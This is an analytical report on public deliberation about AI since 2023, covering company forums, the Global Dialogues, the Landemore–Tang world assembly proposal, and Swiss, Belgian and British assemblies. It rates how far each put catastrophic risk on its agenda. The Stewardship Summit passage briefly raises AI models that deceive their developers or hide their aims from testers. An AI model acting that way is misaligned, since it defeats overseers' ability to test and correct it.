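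Catastrophic risk involves trade-offs, as do the questions that the companies did put to the public. A model that refuses every question about viruses would leave students and doctors without answers, and long delays postpone useful medicines. A forum could therefore be useful, even though hardly anyone would vote for a chatbot that helps make a biological weapon.

Sympathetic researchers also see the existing forums as only a start. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, call Meta's forums and Anthropic's public constitution "initial steps" in a promising direction. They argue that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect the whole of society. How fast to develop AI is plainly such a decision, but newer proposals often still focus on how models behave. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes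 that 100 randomly chosen Americans serve for two years, after three months of briefing, and select three constitutions. AI companies would have to train a model on one of them to win federal contracts. This would give citizens much more power than any company forum has, but no say over whether to build the next model.

In August 2026 Landemore asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to start a global consultation through their chatbots, because no government could reach as many people as quickly. She wanted the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies would not own the result. A month later she and Audrey Tang, who had signed the extinction statement as Taiwan's digital minister, proposed an assembly on the pace of frontier AI that would be independent of both companies and governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) compares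 the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters who trust one another share a stag, but each settles for a hare if he suspects the others will leave. On this account, the companies and the two leading governments would gain more from a shared slowdown than from racing, if each could be sure that the others would slow down too. Evaluators who are invited by the companies and judge them by limits the companies set cannot give rivals that assurance.

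A citizens' assembly also could not, on its own, assure a rival government that a model is safe. Its members could not inspect the model and would have to rely on evaluators, and the rival government would have to trust the people who chose and briefed the members. An assembly could decide how much risk is worth running, but it would first need a briefing on catastrophic risk, and none of the companies' forums is known to have provided one.

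## Global citizens' dialogues

Like some companies, the Collective Intelligence Project has tried to consult people in many countries at once, and its Global Dialogues have reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. No multi-country exercise since ChatGPT's release, including this one, is known to have given participants a session on catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a world assembly on the pace of frontier AI, which would almost have to include such a session, but it remains only a proposal.

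### Seven rounds of the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which had ranked AI risks with 1,000 Americans in June 2023, wanted a cheap way to consult people repeatedly. Its *2024 Annual Report* puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and a global assembly at over $10 million. The first pilot of the Global Dialogues was 10 to 100 times cheaper. It put forty questions to 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages. The company Prolific recruited the participants, who used Remesh, a platform for large online discussions.

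The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* reports that sessions last 15 to 60 minutes. If the pilot kept to these times, participants had at most 90 seconds per question. That is enough time to say whether a chatbot should give medical advice, but not to hear two researchers disagree about losing control of AI. So even if a round included a question on extinction, the round's rating would probably be "mentioned".

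Each round is a borderline case of deliberation. The organisers call it deliberative, and participants can respond to one another on the platform, but it resembles a survey more than a citizens' jury. In reply to a reader, the Collective Intelligence Project described one round as a stratified representative sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That averages about 14 people per country, too few to draw conclusions about most individual countries.

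Outside organisations can influence the agenda more easily here than in most exercises. The Collective Intelligence Project invites companies, governments and charities to submit questions, including about "the risks you're most concerned about", or to commission a whole round. The Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication, commissioned one that asked over 1,000 people in 67 countries how they imagined a future in which humans understood other animals. An organisation worried about extinction could presumably have commissioned a round too, but none is known to have done so, although the British government's AI Safety Institute was a "committed audience" for the Collective Intelligence Project's earlier assemblies.

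The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* summarises seven rounds of dialogues and covers trust, emotional support, companionship, children and jobs. Among participants, 58 per cent trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 55 per cent expected AI to make good jobs harder to find. While 81 per cent saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, 87 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. The summary reports no results on mass death or an irreversible loss of human control.

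Two findings come close to catastrophic risk. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The organisers present this as a finding about trust, though it might alarm someone who fears that societies will gradually hand over decisions to AI. In a round on AI agents, nearly half of the respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* concludes that people may accept agents "under recoverable conditions", where human judgment and recourse remain. The concern was whether users keep control of software acting in their name.

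The programme is rated "not known", though the true rating is probably no higher than "mentioned". The organisers have published the data, so a rater could settle this by searching all the questions. Finding one on catastrophe would not change the number of exercises that reached "discussed".

The same sponsor's two programmes also allow a rough comparison over time. In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, Americans ranked a pool of statements that included the possibility of AI agents taking over. Two years later, the published findings were about how people live with chatbots. This change may reflect the programmes' different purposes rather than the warnings' fading influence on the sponsor, since the first was meant to guide safety tests and the second to track daily life.

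### Other exercises in several countries

In July and August 2024, researchers held lay dialogues on generative AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, each lasting either six or three and a half hours. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* explains that participants discussed a desirable future in one of three areas: education, public service, or arts and culture. They assessed risks, listed the people affected and worked out measures to reach that future. These dialogues gave people far more time per topic than the Global Dialogues did, but the choice of areas left little reason to discuss mass death, because the risks were those of using AI in places such as schools and public offices.

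Boy (2025), in *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority*, reports that the United Nations Development Programme has gathered views on AI through participatory work in 16 countries, ranging from collective design projects to national consultations and dialogues. Because this work combines many local agendas, a single rating for all of it would mean little.

As far as is known, the organisations best placed to hold a true world assembly have not yet held one on AI. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote that such a body was being set up, but with an initial focus on climate and the COP30 conference. Missions Publiques, which held a global dialogue in 2020, before ChatGPT, now supports a campaign for citizens' deliberation on AI.

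| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, seven rounds to 2025 | Over 6,000 in 70 countries | Use of AI, trust, relationships and jobs | Not known, probably no higher than mentioned |
| Lay dialogues, 2024 | People in Nigeria, Japan and Germany | Desirable futures for education, public service or the arts | Not known, probably absent |
| UN Development Programme's work, reported 2025 | People in 16 countries | Varied by country | Not known |

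### Connected by Data's five options

In September 2024, ten months after the People's Panel on AI, Connected by Data published a paper on how to organise global citizen deliberation on AI. Davies summarises its five options in *OpenGovHub discussion*. The designs come from his summary, but who would set each agenda and how catastrophic risk could get onto it are inferences from them.

| Option | Design | Who would set the agenda | How catastrophic risk could enter |
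|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels and public delegates comment on scientific reports or global summits | Mostly the report's authors or the summit's hosts | Through the report or the summit's programme |
| Global assembly | A core assembly chosen by sortition, with self-organised community assemblies around it | The organisers of the core assembly, and each community for itself | Through the core assembly's remit and briefing |
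| Distributed dialogue | Partners hold local dialogues within a common framework | Whoever writes the framework | Through the framework, and then in every country |
| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms gather views at scale for industry and policymakers | The platform's organisers, their clients and, in part, the participants | Through a submitted question or a participant's statement |
| Commissioning body | A funded expert group pays existing deliberative bodies to take up AI topics | The expert group | Through the experts' choice of topic |

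A deliberative review could bring catastrophic risk to lay people without any organiser having to choose the topic. Panels reviewing the Bletchley summit would have had to deal with frontier risk, whereas panels reviewing the Delhi summit could have spent their time on development and access. Scientific reports may be a steadier source because their themes are less likely than those of summits to change every year. A review might still only be rated "mentioned". In the People's Panel, an early version of this option, members saw recordings from Bletchley but had no session on the dangers discussed there.

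A distributed dialogue would use the same framework in every participating country. If that framework included an hour on loss of control over AI, people in forty countries might discuss the subject, but otherwise nobody would. Either result would count in the tally as one sponsor's choice, however many countries took part.

A commissioning body could get a single neglected topic onto an agenda simply by paying an existing assembly to take it up. Davies's example is the environmental impact of AI, which a standing climate assembly could consider. No assembly is such an obvious fit for catastrophic risk, so to cover it a commissioning body would have to persuade a health or climate assembly to add a subject far from its expertise, or set up a new assembly.

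### The Citizens' Track in Geneva

The options reappeared in 2026 as demands on the United Nations. General Assembly resolution 79/325 had established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes as a platform for governments and other stakeholders. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A few days earlier, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Kawamori, 2026) presented the meeting's central question as whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without "catastrophic harm". That phrase need not mean mass death, but this framing put the gravest dangers closer to the centre than the Paris or Delhi summits had.

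Two accounts agree, however, that the delegates were officials, experts, companies and civil society groups rather than members of the general public. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, counts around 4,000 stakeholders from more than 170 countries and calls the discussions open, transparent and inclusive. Richardson, who attended for an interfaith organisation, describes a closed meeting in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1*, with delegates from about 100 countries whom the organisers had reviewed beforehand. The counts may differ because one includes side events or registrations.

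Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had asked in May for the meeting to lay the groundwork for a "Citizens' Track". It also asked for the findings of existing public dialogues to be displayed at the venue and in the sessions, and for the UN's new scientific panel on AI to address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. A Citizens' Track on these terms would have brought the agendas of earlier dialogues to Geneva. Those agendas mostly left out catastrophic risk, so the public input to a meeting about "catastrophic harm" would have been mostly about other subjects.

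The Citizens' Track on AI is now a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, including the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign aims to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, involve people in local decisions about AI that affect them, and understand how experiences of AI differ.

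The campaign launched a white paper and took part in events around the Dialogue, including a convening it coordinated with the UN human rights office and others. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups concerned with free expression and privacy, reports that part of the convening began with a talk by the Dialogue's two co-chairs. Participants then split into four groups that matched the Dialogue's themes. The convening was a stakeholder meeting, and there is no known panel of lay people connected to Geneva.

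A later citizens' review could draw on the work of the scientific panel, whose 40 experts prepared a preliminary report on the risks and opportunities of AI for the Geneva meeting. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed both of the 2023 warnings. He said that commercial and geopolitical interests were "largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI, according to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. He called for a coordinated international and democratic approach. If the report follows his emphasis, lay panels that studied it would hear about the pace of AI development.

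Since Geneva, the campaign has sent recommendations for the next Dialogue to the UN and begun designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington in September 2026. Communities that use the toolkit will choose their own subjects, and most will probably choose a local one, such as schools or a data centre. The toolkit is still the easiest place to add a briefing on catastrophic risk, because its designers would write it once and any community could use it.

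### The argument for a world assembly on pace

Landemore and Tang had been making a similar case since 2023. Three weeks after the extinction statement, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) recommended using randomly selected citizens for decisions about AI. In August 2026 Landemore recalled that the three had called for deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She feared there was no longer time for this and proposed three stages instead. AI chatbots would first consult the public and produce an interim draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and then a global assembly could amend or replace the draft.

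Her August questions were what people want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. She wrote that "doomism" was a terrible organising principle, and that world leaders should protect people from extinction while the public should be asked what AI is for. The division of labour around Bletchley was similar. Participants could have named a catastrophe as something AI must never cause, but no one would have briefed them on it.

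By 23 September, Landemore and Tang wanted an assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. The companies' leaders had by then called for a slowdown, but Landemore and Tang argued that an agreement among them would not be enough, because the governments in Washington and Beijing are racing each other as well. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win if the United States slowed down, and a pact among American companies would leave them that excuse for racing.

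Landemore and Tang also argue that neither race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If either were, only an authority that could punish defectors could stop it. They think both races are stag hunts, in which each side would rather cooperate but defects when it loses faith in the others. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace their work or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first company, using invented numbers.

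| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Pacing is better by 4 to 3 if the rival paces, and racing is better by 2 to 0 if the rival races. The company's best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the rival pacing. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so pacing is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. A mechanism that raised *p* from a half to three-quarters would change the company's decision without any threat of punishment.

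Confidence is harder to achieve with more players, because in the parable a single defector loses the stag for everyone. If a company had five rivals and thought each one 90 per cent likely to pace, independently of the others, it would put the chance of all five pacing at only 59 per cent. With the values in the table, the company would race.

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides trust. Outside evaluators could do much of the verification, but rivals have little reason to trust people whom the companies invited. A citizens' assembly that reflected humanity's diversity would serve as the witness. Choosing members by lot is appealing because no company or government picks them, and few of them would have a stake in who wins.

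### Objections and steps since

The weakest part of the argument is its ranking of the outcomes. A race is a stag hunt only if each side values a shared slowdown more than a lead of its own. Landemore and Tang think this holds because a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone. But suppose a lone lead is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. With a 40 per cent chance of disaster, it is worth 3 on average, as in the table. If the chance is below 20 per cent, it is worth more than the 4 from a shared slowdown, and if the other values stay the same, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks the extinction warnings exaggerated would therefore race even if it fully trusted its rival, and no witness could change that. An assembly might still help in a different role, by persuading voters that the danger is real. That would make racing politically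 riskier for a democratic government, but it would hardly work in China.

The assembly's neutrality is also doubtful. The summary above the essay, which editors may have written, presents an assembly as something that could slow AI down. But members who had heard the evidence might want AI to develop faster, and a remit that treated a slowdown as the purpose would not reassure anyone who disagreed. Tang's own position is less simple. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang told a Japanese broadcaster that AI tools range from bicycles to rockets, that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power for the least understood systems should go to safer uses instead. Members could not choose that policy on a ballot offering only "faster" and "slower".

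Both governments would have to trust the selection too. Washington would need to believe that members from China could vote against their government's interests without fear, and Beijing would need to believe that organisers from western universities and charities had written a fair briefing. Funding raises a similar problem, because Landemore asked the AI companies for resources in August, while the September proposal needs independence from them. Tang, a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, also helped judge a Global Dialogues competition alongside an OpenAI researcher, and OpenAI hosted an event on the competition. Nothing suggests that this influenced a proposal that would constrain OpenAI, but a suspicious government could use it as an excuse to reject it.

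Any assembly of this size would struggle to act quickly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* accepts that an emergency may leave little time to deliberate, and suggests that an assembly meet beforehand to set limits on what officials may do. An assembly could later review whether officials had kept to those limits, a role close to that of witness. This is a good answer for a sudden crisis, but it assumes the assembly has already met, and recruiting and briefing people across the world would take many months.

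The assembly's conclusions would probably lack legal force. Landemore compared the global AI constitution in her August plan to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which gained influence over decades. She conceded that many signatories violate the declaration daily. Such slow influence could suit a statement of what AI is for, but it is a poor fit for a stag hunt in which each company has to decide this year whether to trust its rivals.

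In the first two weeks after publication, the proposal led to more discussion but no known sponsor, budget or date. Landemore (2026) discussed public participation in AI governance on 6 October on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on the legal website Lawfare. The next day, Lawfare published *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang by Frazier (2026). If someone commissions the assembly, its rating will depend on what the briefing covers. If members heard only about jobs and electricity before voting on pace, the agenda would rate "absent", even though Landemore and Tang proposed the assembly partly because of extinction risk.

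## National, regional and university assemblies since 2023

Since 2023, universities, an engineering academy, a patients' platform and the Belgian government have run six deliberations on AI that had no link to an AI summit and no AI company as sponsor. None is known to have included a session on catastrophic risk. The best documented is a citizens' assembly of 40 people drawn from the respondents to a 2025 survey in French-speaking Switzerland. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the assembly's 20 proposals dealt with that danger.

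### The Swiss survey

The AI centre at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association specialising in sortition, designed the process. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. 734 people who received a letter filled in an online questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, weighting the draw by age, sex, education and political position.

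The questionnaire asked how concerned people were about six possible problems.

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Malicious uses, such as hacking and cyberattacks | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Job losses through automation | 59% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

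Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Privacy received 36.4 per cent of all answers, ethical guidelines and transparency 21.8 per cent, "prevention of uncontrolled or dangerous AI" 21.3 per cent, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers 9.1 per cent. Since 68 per cent of respondents chose privacy, about 40 per cent must have chosen the prevention of uncontrolled AI. Loss of control ranked above two of the most familiar present harms, a comparison that most of the studies in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 review did not allow.

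The wording limits what this proves. Respondents could have taken "too powerful or uncontrollable" to mean a system that permanently escapes human control, or just as easily a social media algorithm that nobody seems able to correct. "Uncontrolled or dangerous" is broader still. Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put some people off.

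The organisers gave little prominence to the finding that most respondents were worried about uncontrollable AI. The Swiss executive summary gives figures for malicious uses, deepfakes, privacy and job losses but omits uncontrollable AI, which ranked between the concerns at 65 and 59 per cent. The organisers' key message on policy priorities names data protection and ethics, although preventing uncontrolled AI was only half a point behind ethics. The EPFL AI Center's news item, *AI, good servant, bad master*, opens with cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. These were the top three concerns, a natural choice for a news item, but the omission from the executive summary is harder to explain. The AI Fringe's report likewise left out the People's Panel's request for protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

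### How the assembly chose its subjects

The members chose their own subjects after hearing from speakers the organisers had selected. On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs, and also covered open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the Swiss parliament discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. The next morning, Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++ spoke about the transition AI is bringing.

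Small groups then listed the issues they thought important, and the whole assembly voted on them. By the end of the first weekend they had eight clusters of issues. Two weeks later they cut these to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. On the last day they drafted proposals on the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible practices. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent audit body and a task force against cybercrime.

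The preamble, based on members' spontaneous remarks, comes closest to the 2023 warnings. It says that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and calls for limits on AI systems' capacity to decide for themselves, though none of the proposals sets such a limit. But members wanted limits because they did not want AI making decisions in their place. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* uses "meaningful human control" in this narrower sense.

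Members could have raised loss of control themselves, and may simply have cared more about other things. People can worry about a danger and still prefer to spend four days on matters where they have something to propose. The 40 members may also have been less worried than the 734 respondents. But the talks probably mattered too. At the Irish Citizens' Assembly, topics that experts raised tended to return in later sessions, and something similar seems to have happened in Lausanne. After EPFL's own speaker had described Swiss initiatives, members called for lasting public funding for AI research and gave EPFL and Apertus, an open Swiss language model, as examples. They did not feel steered, and rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Still, nobody had told them what a loss of control might look like or what a government could do about it. The organisers' report also does not identify the cluster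 that members dropped, which may have been about loss of control.

The rating is "mentioned" because every member answered a question about uncontrollable AI in the organisers' questionnaire before the first session, though no session returned to the subject. The questionnaire is not strictly one of the four documents that decide a rating, so a stricter rater would choose "absent". That would not change the number of exercises that reached "discussed".

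### Belgium's panel

The Belgian government tried even less to influence the members of the citizens' panel it held in 2024 as part of its presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the Belgian foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs), the government chose AI because it had recently become "an extremely hot topic". The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that 16,200 letters brought 1,170 volunteers, from whom the organisers selected 60. The panel met over three weekends between February and April. It had to say how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

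The organisers decided against an opening lecture on AI and its challenges because it would have imposed a "framework". Instead, members would start from their own thoughts and feelings, and the experts would respond. This design should have made it easy for a member who feared extinction to put it on the agenda. The topics members chose were climate, health, work, education, democracy and media, Europe's autonomy, its position in the world, and defence and security.

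Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers framed the subject anyway. Instead of a briefing, members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as medicine, weapons, job placement and the media. They also received a list of books, films and television series. The list included the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew, and the book *The Coming Wave*, in which a co-founder of DeepMind warns that AI and synthetic biology could lead to catastrophe if states fail to contain them.

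The reading list barely justifies a rating of "mentioned", since members could ignore it. A careful rater might prefer "not known", because it is unknown what most of the more than 40 experts said. A session on loss of control would probably have left some trace in the panel's nine key messages, but they contain none. They cover jobs, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human involvement in decisions. On defence, the panel wanted people to bear ultimate responsibility in war, but could accept a machine's decision if people had controlled the data behind it.

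The members did think of weapons of mass destruction. The introduction to their report contains a poem by one of them that places AI in a line with TNT and the splitting of the atom. The panel also cited nuclear weapons, along with landmines and the climate, as a precedent for international agreements, but did not suggest that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons. It wanted AI agreements on ethics (including the use of AI in armed conflict), the climate and social justice.

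Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it gave the appearance of public support to a policy already settled under the influence of large technology companies. Their most serious evidence is that the organisers thought members too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" this. That is hard to defend, because the organisers had promised to let the members' views set the direction. Petit and Oleart also note that the questions took the further development of AI for granted, and that the speakers included no trade unions or groups campaigning on digital rights or labour. These groups mostly campaign on present harms, so the panel may have heard too little from critics of any kind.

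The panel did disagree with official policy, so the accusation goes too far in one respect. The panel wanted the European Union's AI Act to treat deepfakes as high-risk, suggested taxing profits made with AI, and raised the idea of a universal basic income. Press Club Brussels reported "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act. Petit and Oleart acknowledge that their approach is somewhat subjective and that they could follow only the French-speaking working groups.

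Average trust in AI among members rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 during the panel, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers take this as confirmation that citizen panels transform attitudes. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from deliberation rather than the choice of speakers. The Swiss members also came to view AI more favourably.

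### Remits about public services

In Britain, some organisers took their topics from existing policy. In September 2024, ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, held dialogues with 40 members of the public in Liverpool and Cambridge. Each group discussed one of the new Labour government's missions: crime and policing, education, health, or energy and net zero. Participants wanted more openness about AI in public services, regulators with real powers, public benefit placed above profit, and protection against cyberattacks and fraud.

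Nobody wrote these missions with AI in mind, and none of them leaves much room to discuss extinction. Hopkins Van Mil and the Kavli Centre had also worked on the People's Panel, but its members had an open remit. A group in Liverpool that had to discuss net zero had little reason to bring up weapons of mass destruction. The rating is "not known, probably absent", the same as for Meta's forum on AI agents.

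The Royal Academy of Engineering held public events called People's AI Stewardship Summits in Belfast, Glasgow, Liverpool, Swansea and finally London. They were unconnected with the governments' AI summits. The Academy's *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025) describes the London event of 14 July 2025, where members of the public spent a day discussing health and transport with entrepreneurs, policymakers and academics. Participants' fears included misdiagnosis, surveillance, accidents with driverless vehicles and the power of private companies. One group proposed "red buttons" to keep people in charge of automated transport.

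A talk by Stefan Sarkadi of King's College London on deception by AI systems came close to a central question about frontier AI. Researchers who fear a loss of control worry particularly about models that deceive their developers. But Sarkadi asked how to manage malicious deception without losing helpful uses, such as in therapy. The group concluded that deceptive AI is a tool that people shape for their own ends, and worried about disinformation. A talk on whether a model might hide its aims from its testers would have partly overlapped with his and changed the rating.

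At the end of the day, each participant distributed five star stickers among eight statements about AI. The statement that AI should support human decisions and not replace them received the most stars, 52, followed by inclusive AI with 42 and trustworthy AI with 36. The Academy's staff had written the statements from common views at the four earlier summits. This was a sensible way to check whether Londoners agreed with people elsewhere, but it meant that a subject missing in Belfast or Swansea was unlikely to be among the statements in London. The London agenda rates "absent". The series counts once because it had one sponsor and one format.

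Two further exercises are less well documented. In Ireland, IPPOSI, a platform for patients' organisations, science and industry, convened a jury of 24 people that met from September to December 2024. The jury made 25 recommendations on AI in health care, based on the belief that AI should work alongside people (Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). *Finally having a say on AI* (Schild) describes a German assembly on "AI and Freedom", whose 40 members were randomly selected from Baden-Württemberg and met over several months. A research centre on science communication organised it with funding from the Volkswagen Foundation. The state's science minister welcomed its recommendations as a stimulus for AI research (University of Tübingen, 2025). Both exercises are rated "not known". "Absent" is likely for the Irish jury because its remit was health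 care. The German assembly is harder to guess, because a discussion of freedom could include the fear that people will gradually surrender decisions to machines.

No national citizens' assembly devoted to AI is known to have met in 2025 or 2026. An Irish parliamentary committee has called for one twice, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* makes the same call to the British government on behalf of a one-day event of 99 people. The University of Edinburgh School of Informatics' *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* dates the event to March 2026. Some participants came from the wider public, but the organisers called it a stakeholder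 assembly, with participants from government, the health service, finance and academia, so it is not counted here. Its subjects were skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

### What an open call for comment does differently

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three governments' open calls for comment on AI.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
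|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | AI models with openly available weights |
| Open | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 20 February–27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| Official reply | Interim report in January 2024 | Final roadmap six days after the close | Report in July 2024 |

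The American call came closer to the subject of the 2023 warnings than any of the six deliberations. It concerned whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which led to the call, defined these models partly by whether they could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, or could evade human control. So an open call can cover catastrophic risk without a sponsor organising a panel on it.

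But people who respond to an open call do not have to weigh the risk. The American agency published nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. They did not hear from one another or from experts with opposing views. About a third of the individuals responded anonymously, and this group strongly favoured open models. Members of a mini-public with the same remit would have had to listen to the case for restricting such models before they answered.

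Aaronson and Moreno criticise the low response, which was well under one per cent of the population in each country. Population share is a poor test, since the 40 members of the Swiss assembly were also a tiny share of their region. Self-selection among commenters matters more. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the call for comments opened and did not attach it to the announcement. Of the 73 responses, 42 came from academics and three from civil society organisations. A larger response would not necessarily have been more representative if the additional comments had come only from academics.

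High participation also doesn't guarantee deliberation. A French online consultation, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025), drew 33,922 participants and 1,025 proposals on how AI could improve life in France while limiting the risks. Participants cast 102,236 votes, about three each, so the typical participant judged very few of the proposals.

Australia went furthest towards discussion, with a town hall and 11 roundtables that drew 549 people in all. It did not reveal who they were, so it is unclear whether the events were more than stakeholder meetings. Its call for responses overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to respond. If so, many respondents probably had a present harm in mind.

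They conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This is fair to Colombia, whose final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, although the ministry told them it had used the comments. It is also fair to the United States, where the agency said it had listened but did not show what it had changed. It is harsh on Australia, which published an account of what it had heard and set up a temporary expert group, partly in response to submissions.

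It is unclear whether the deliberations have had more effect. Belgian officials promised to pass the panel's messages on to politicians, while the organisers described them as a message to society. The EPFL AI Center calls the Swiss proposals a working basis for further reflection. No law or decision is known to have followed from either.

### The share at each level

| Exercise | Sponsor | Participants | Rating |
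|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel, Belgium, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60, chosen by lot | Mentioned |
| Dialogues in Liverpool and Cambridge, 2024 | ai@cam | 40 | Not known, probably absent |
| Citizens' jury on health care, Ireland, 2024 | IPPOSI | 24 | Not known, probably absent |
| Stewardship Summits, 2024–25 | Royal Academy of Engineering | Five public events | Absent |
| Assembly on AI and freedom, Baden-Württemberg, reported 2025 | RHET AI, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation | 40, chosen by lot | Not known |
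| Citizens' Assembly, French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | 40, chosen by lot | Mentioned |

None of the six exercises is known to have discussed catastrophic risk or put it to a decision. Two are rated "mentioned", one "absent" and three "not known". Both mentions are slight, since one rests on a questionnaire and the other on a reading list. None of the five exercises before ChatGPT is known to have mentioned catastrophic risk, but even if timing made no difference, there would be a 27 per cent chance of both mentions falling among the six later exercises.

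None of the three rated exercises reached "discussed". By the calculation used for the five exercises before ChatGPT, organisers of this kind could still have included a session on catastrophic risk up to about 63 per cent of the time. If the three undocumented exercises also fell short, that limit would drop to about 40 per cent.

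## Did public concern change the agendas?

If public concern changed the agendas, worry about catastrophic risk should have risen before sponsors commissioned their exercises, agendas should have changed most where worry rose most, and organisers should have cited that worry when they explained their remits. In British polls, more people named AI as a threat to human survival in 2023, before most of the exercises described so far. But comparable worry in the United States later fell back, agendas hardly changed, and no organiser is known to have chosen a subject because the public feared catastrophe.

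### Polls that repeated a question

Polls can show a trend only if pollsters repeat a question in the same words. Such data on AI are rare, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. Most series that began before ChatGPT measure general unease about AI.

The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release (Pew Research Center 2026). It had risen to 52 per cent by the first week of August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. In June 2026 it was 52 per cent, in a survey of 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2021 question described AI slightly differently, but the next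 result differed by only one point, so the wording probably mattered little. Sponsors who set their remits from autumn 2023 onwards therefore did so after a large rise in concern. However, the question is about daily life, so the answers do not separate fear of unemployment from fear of extinction.

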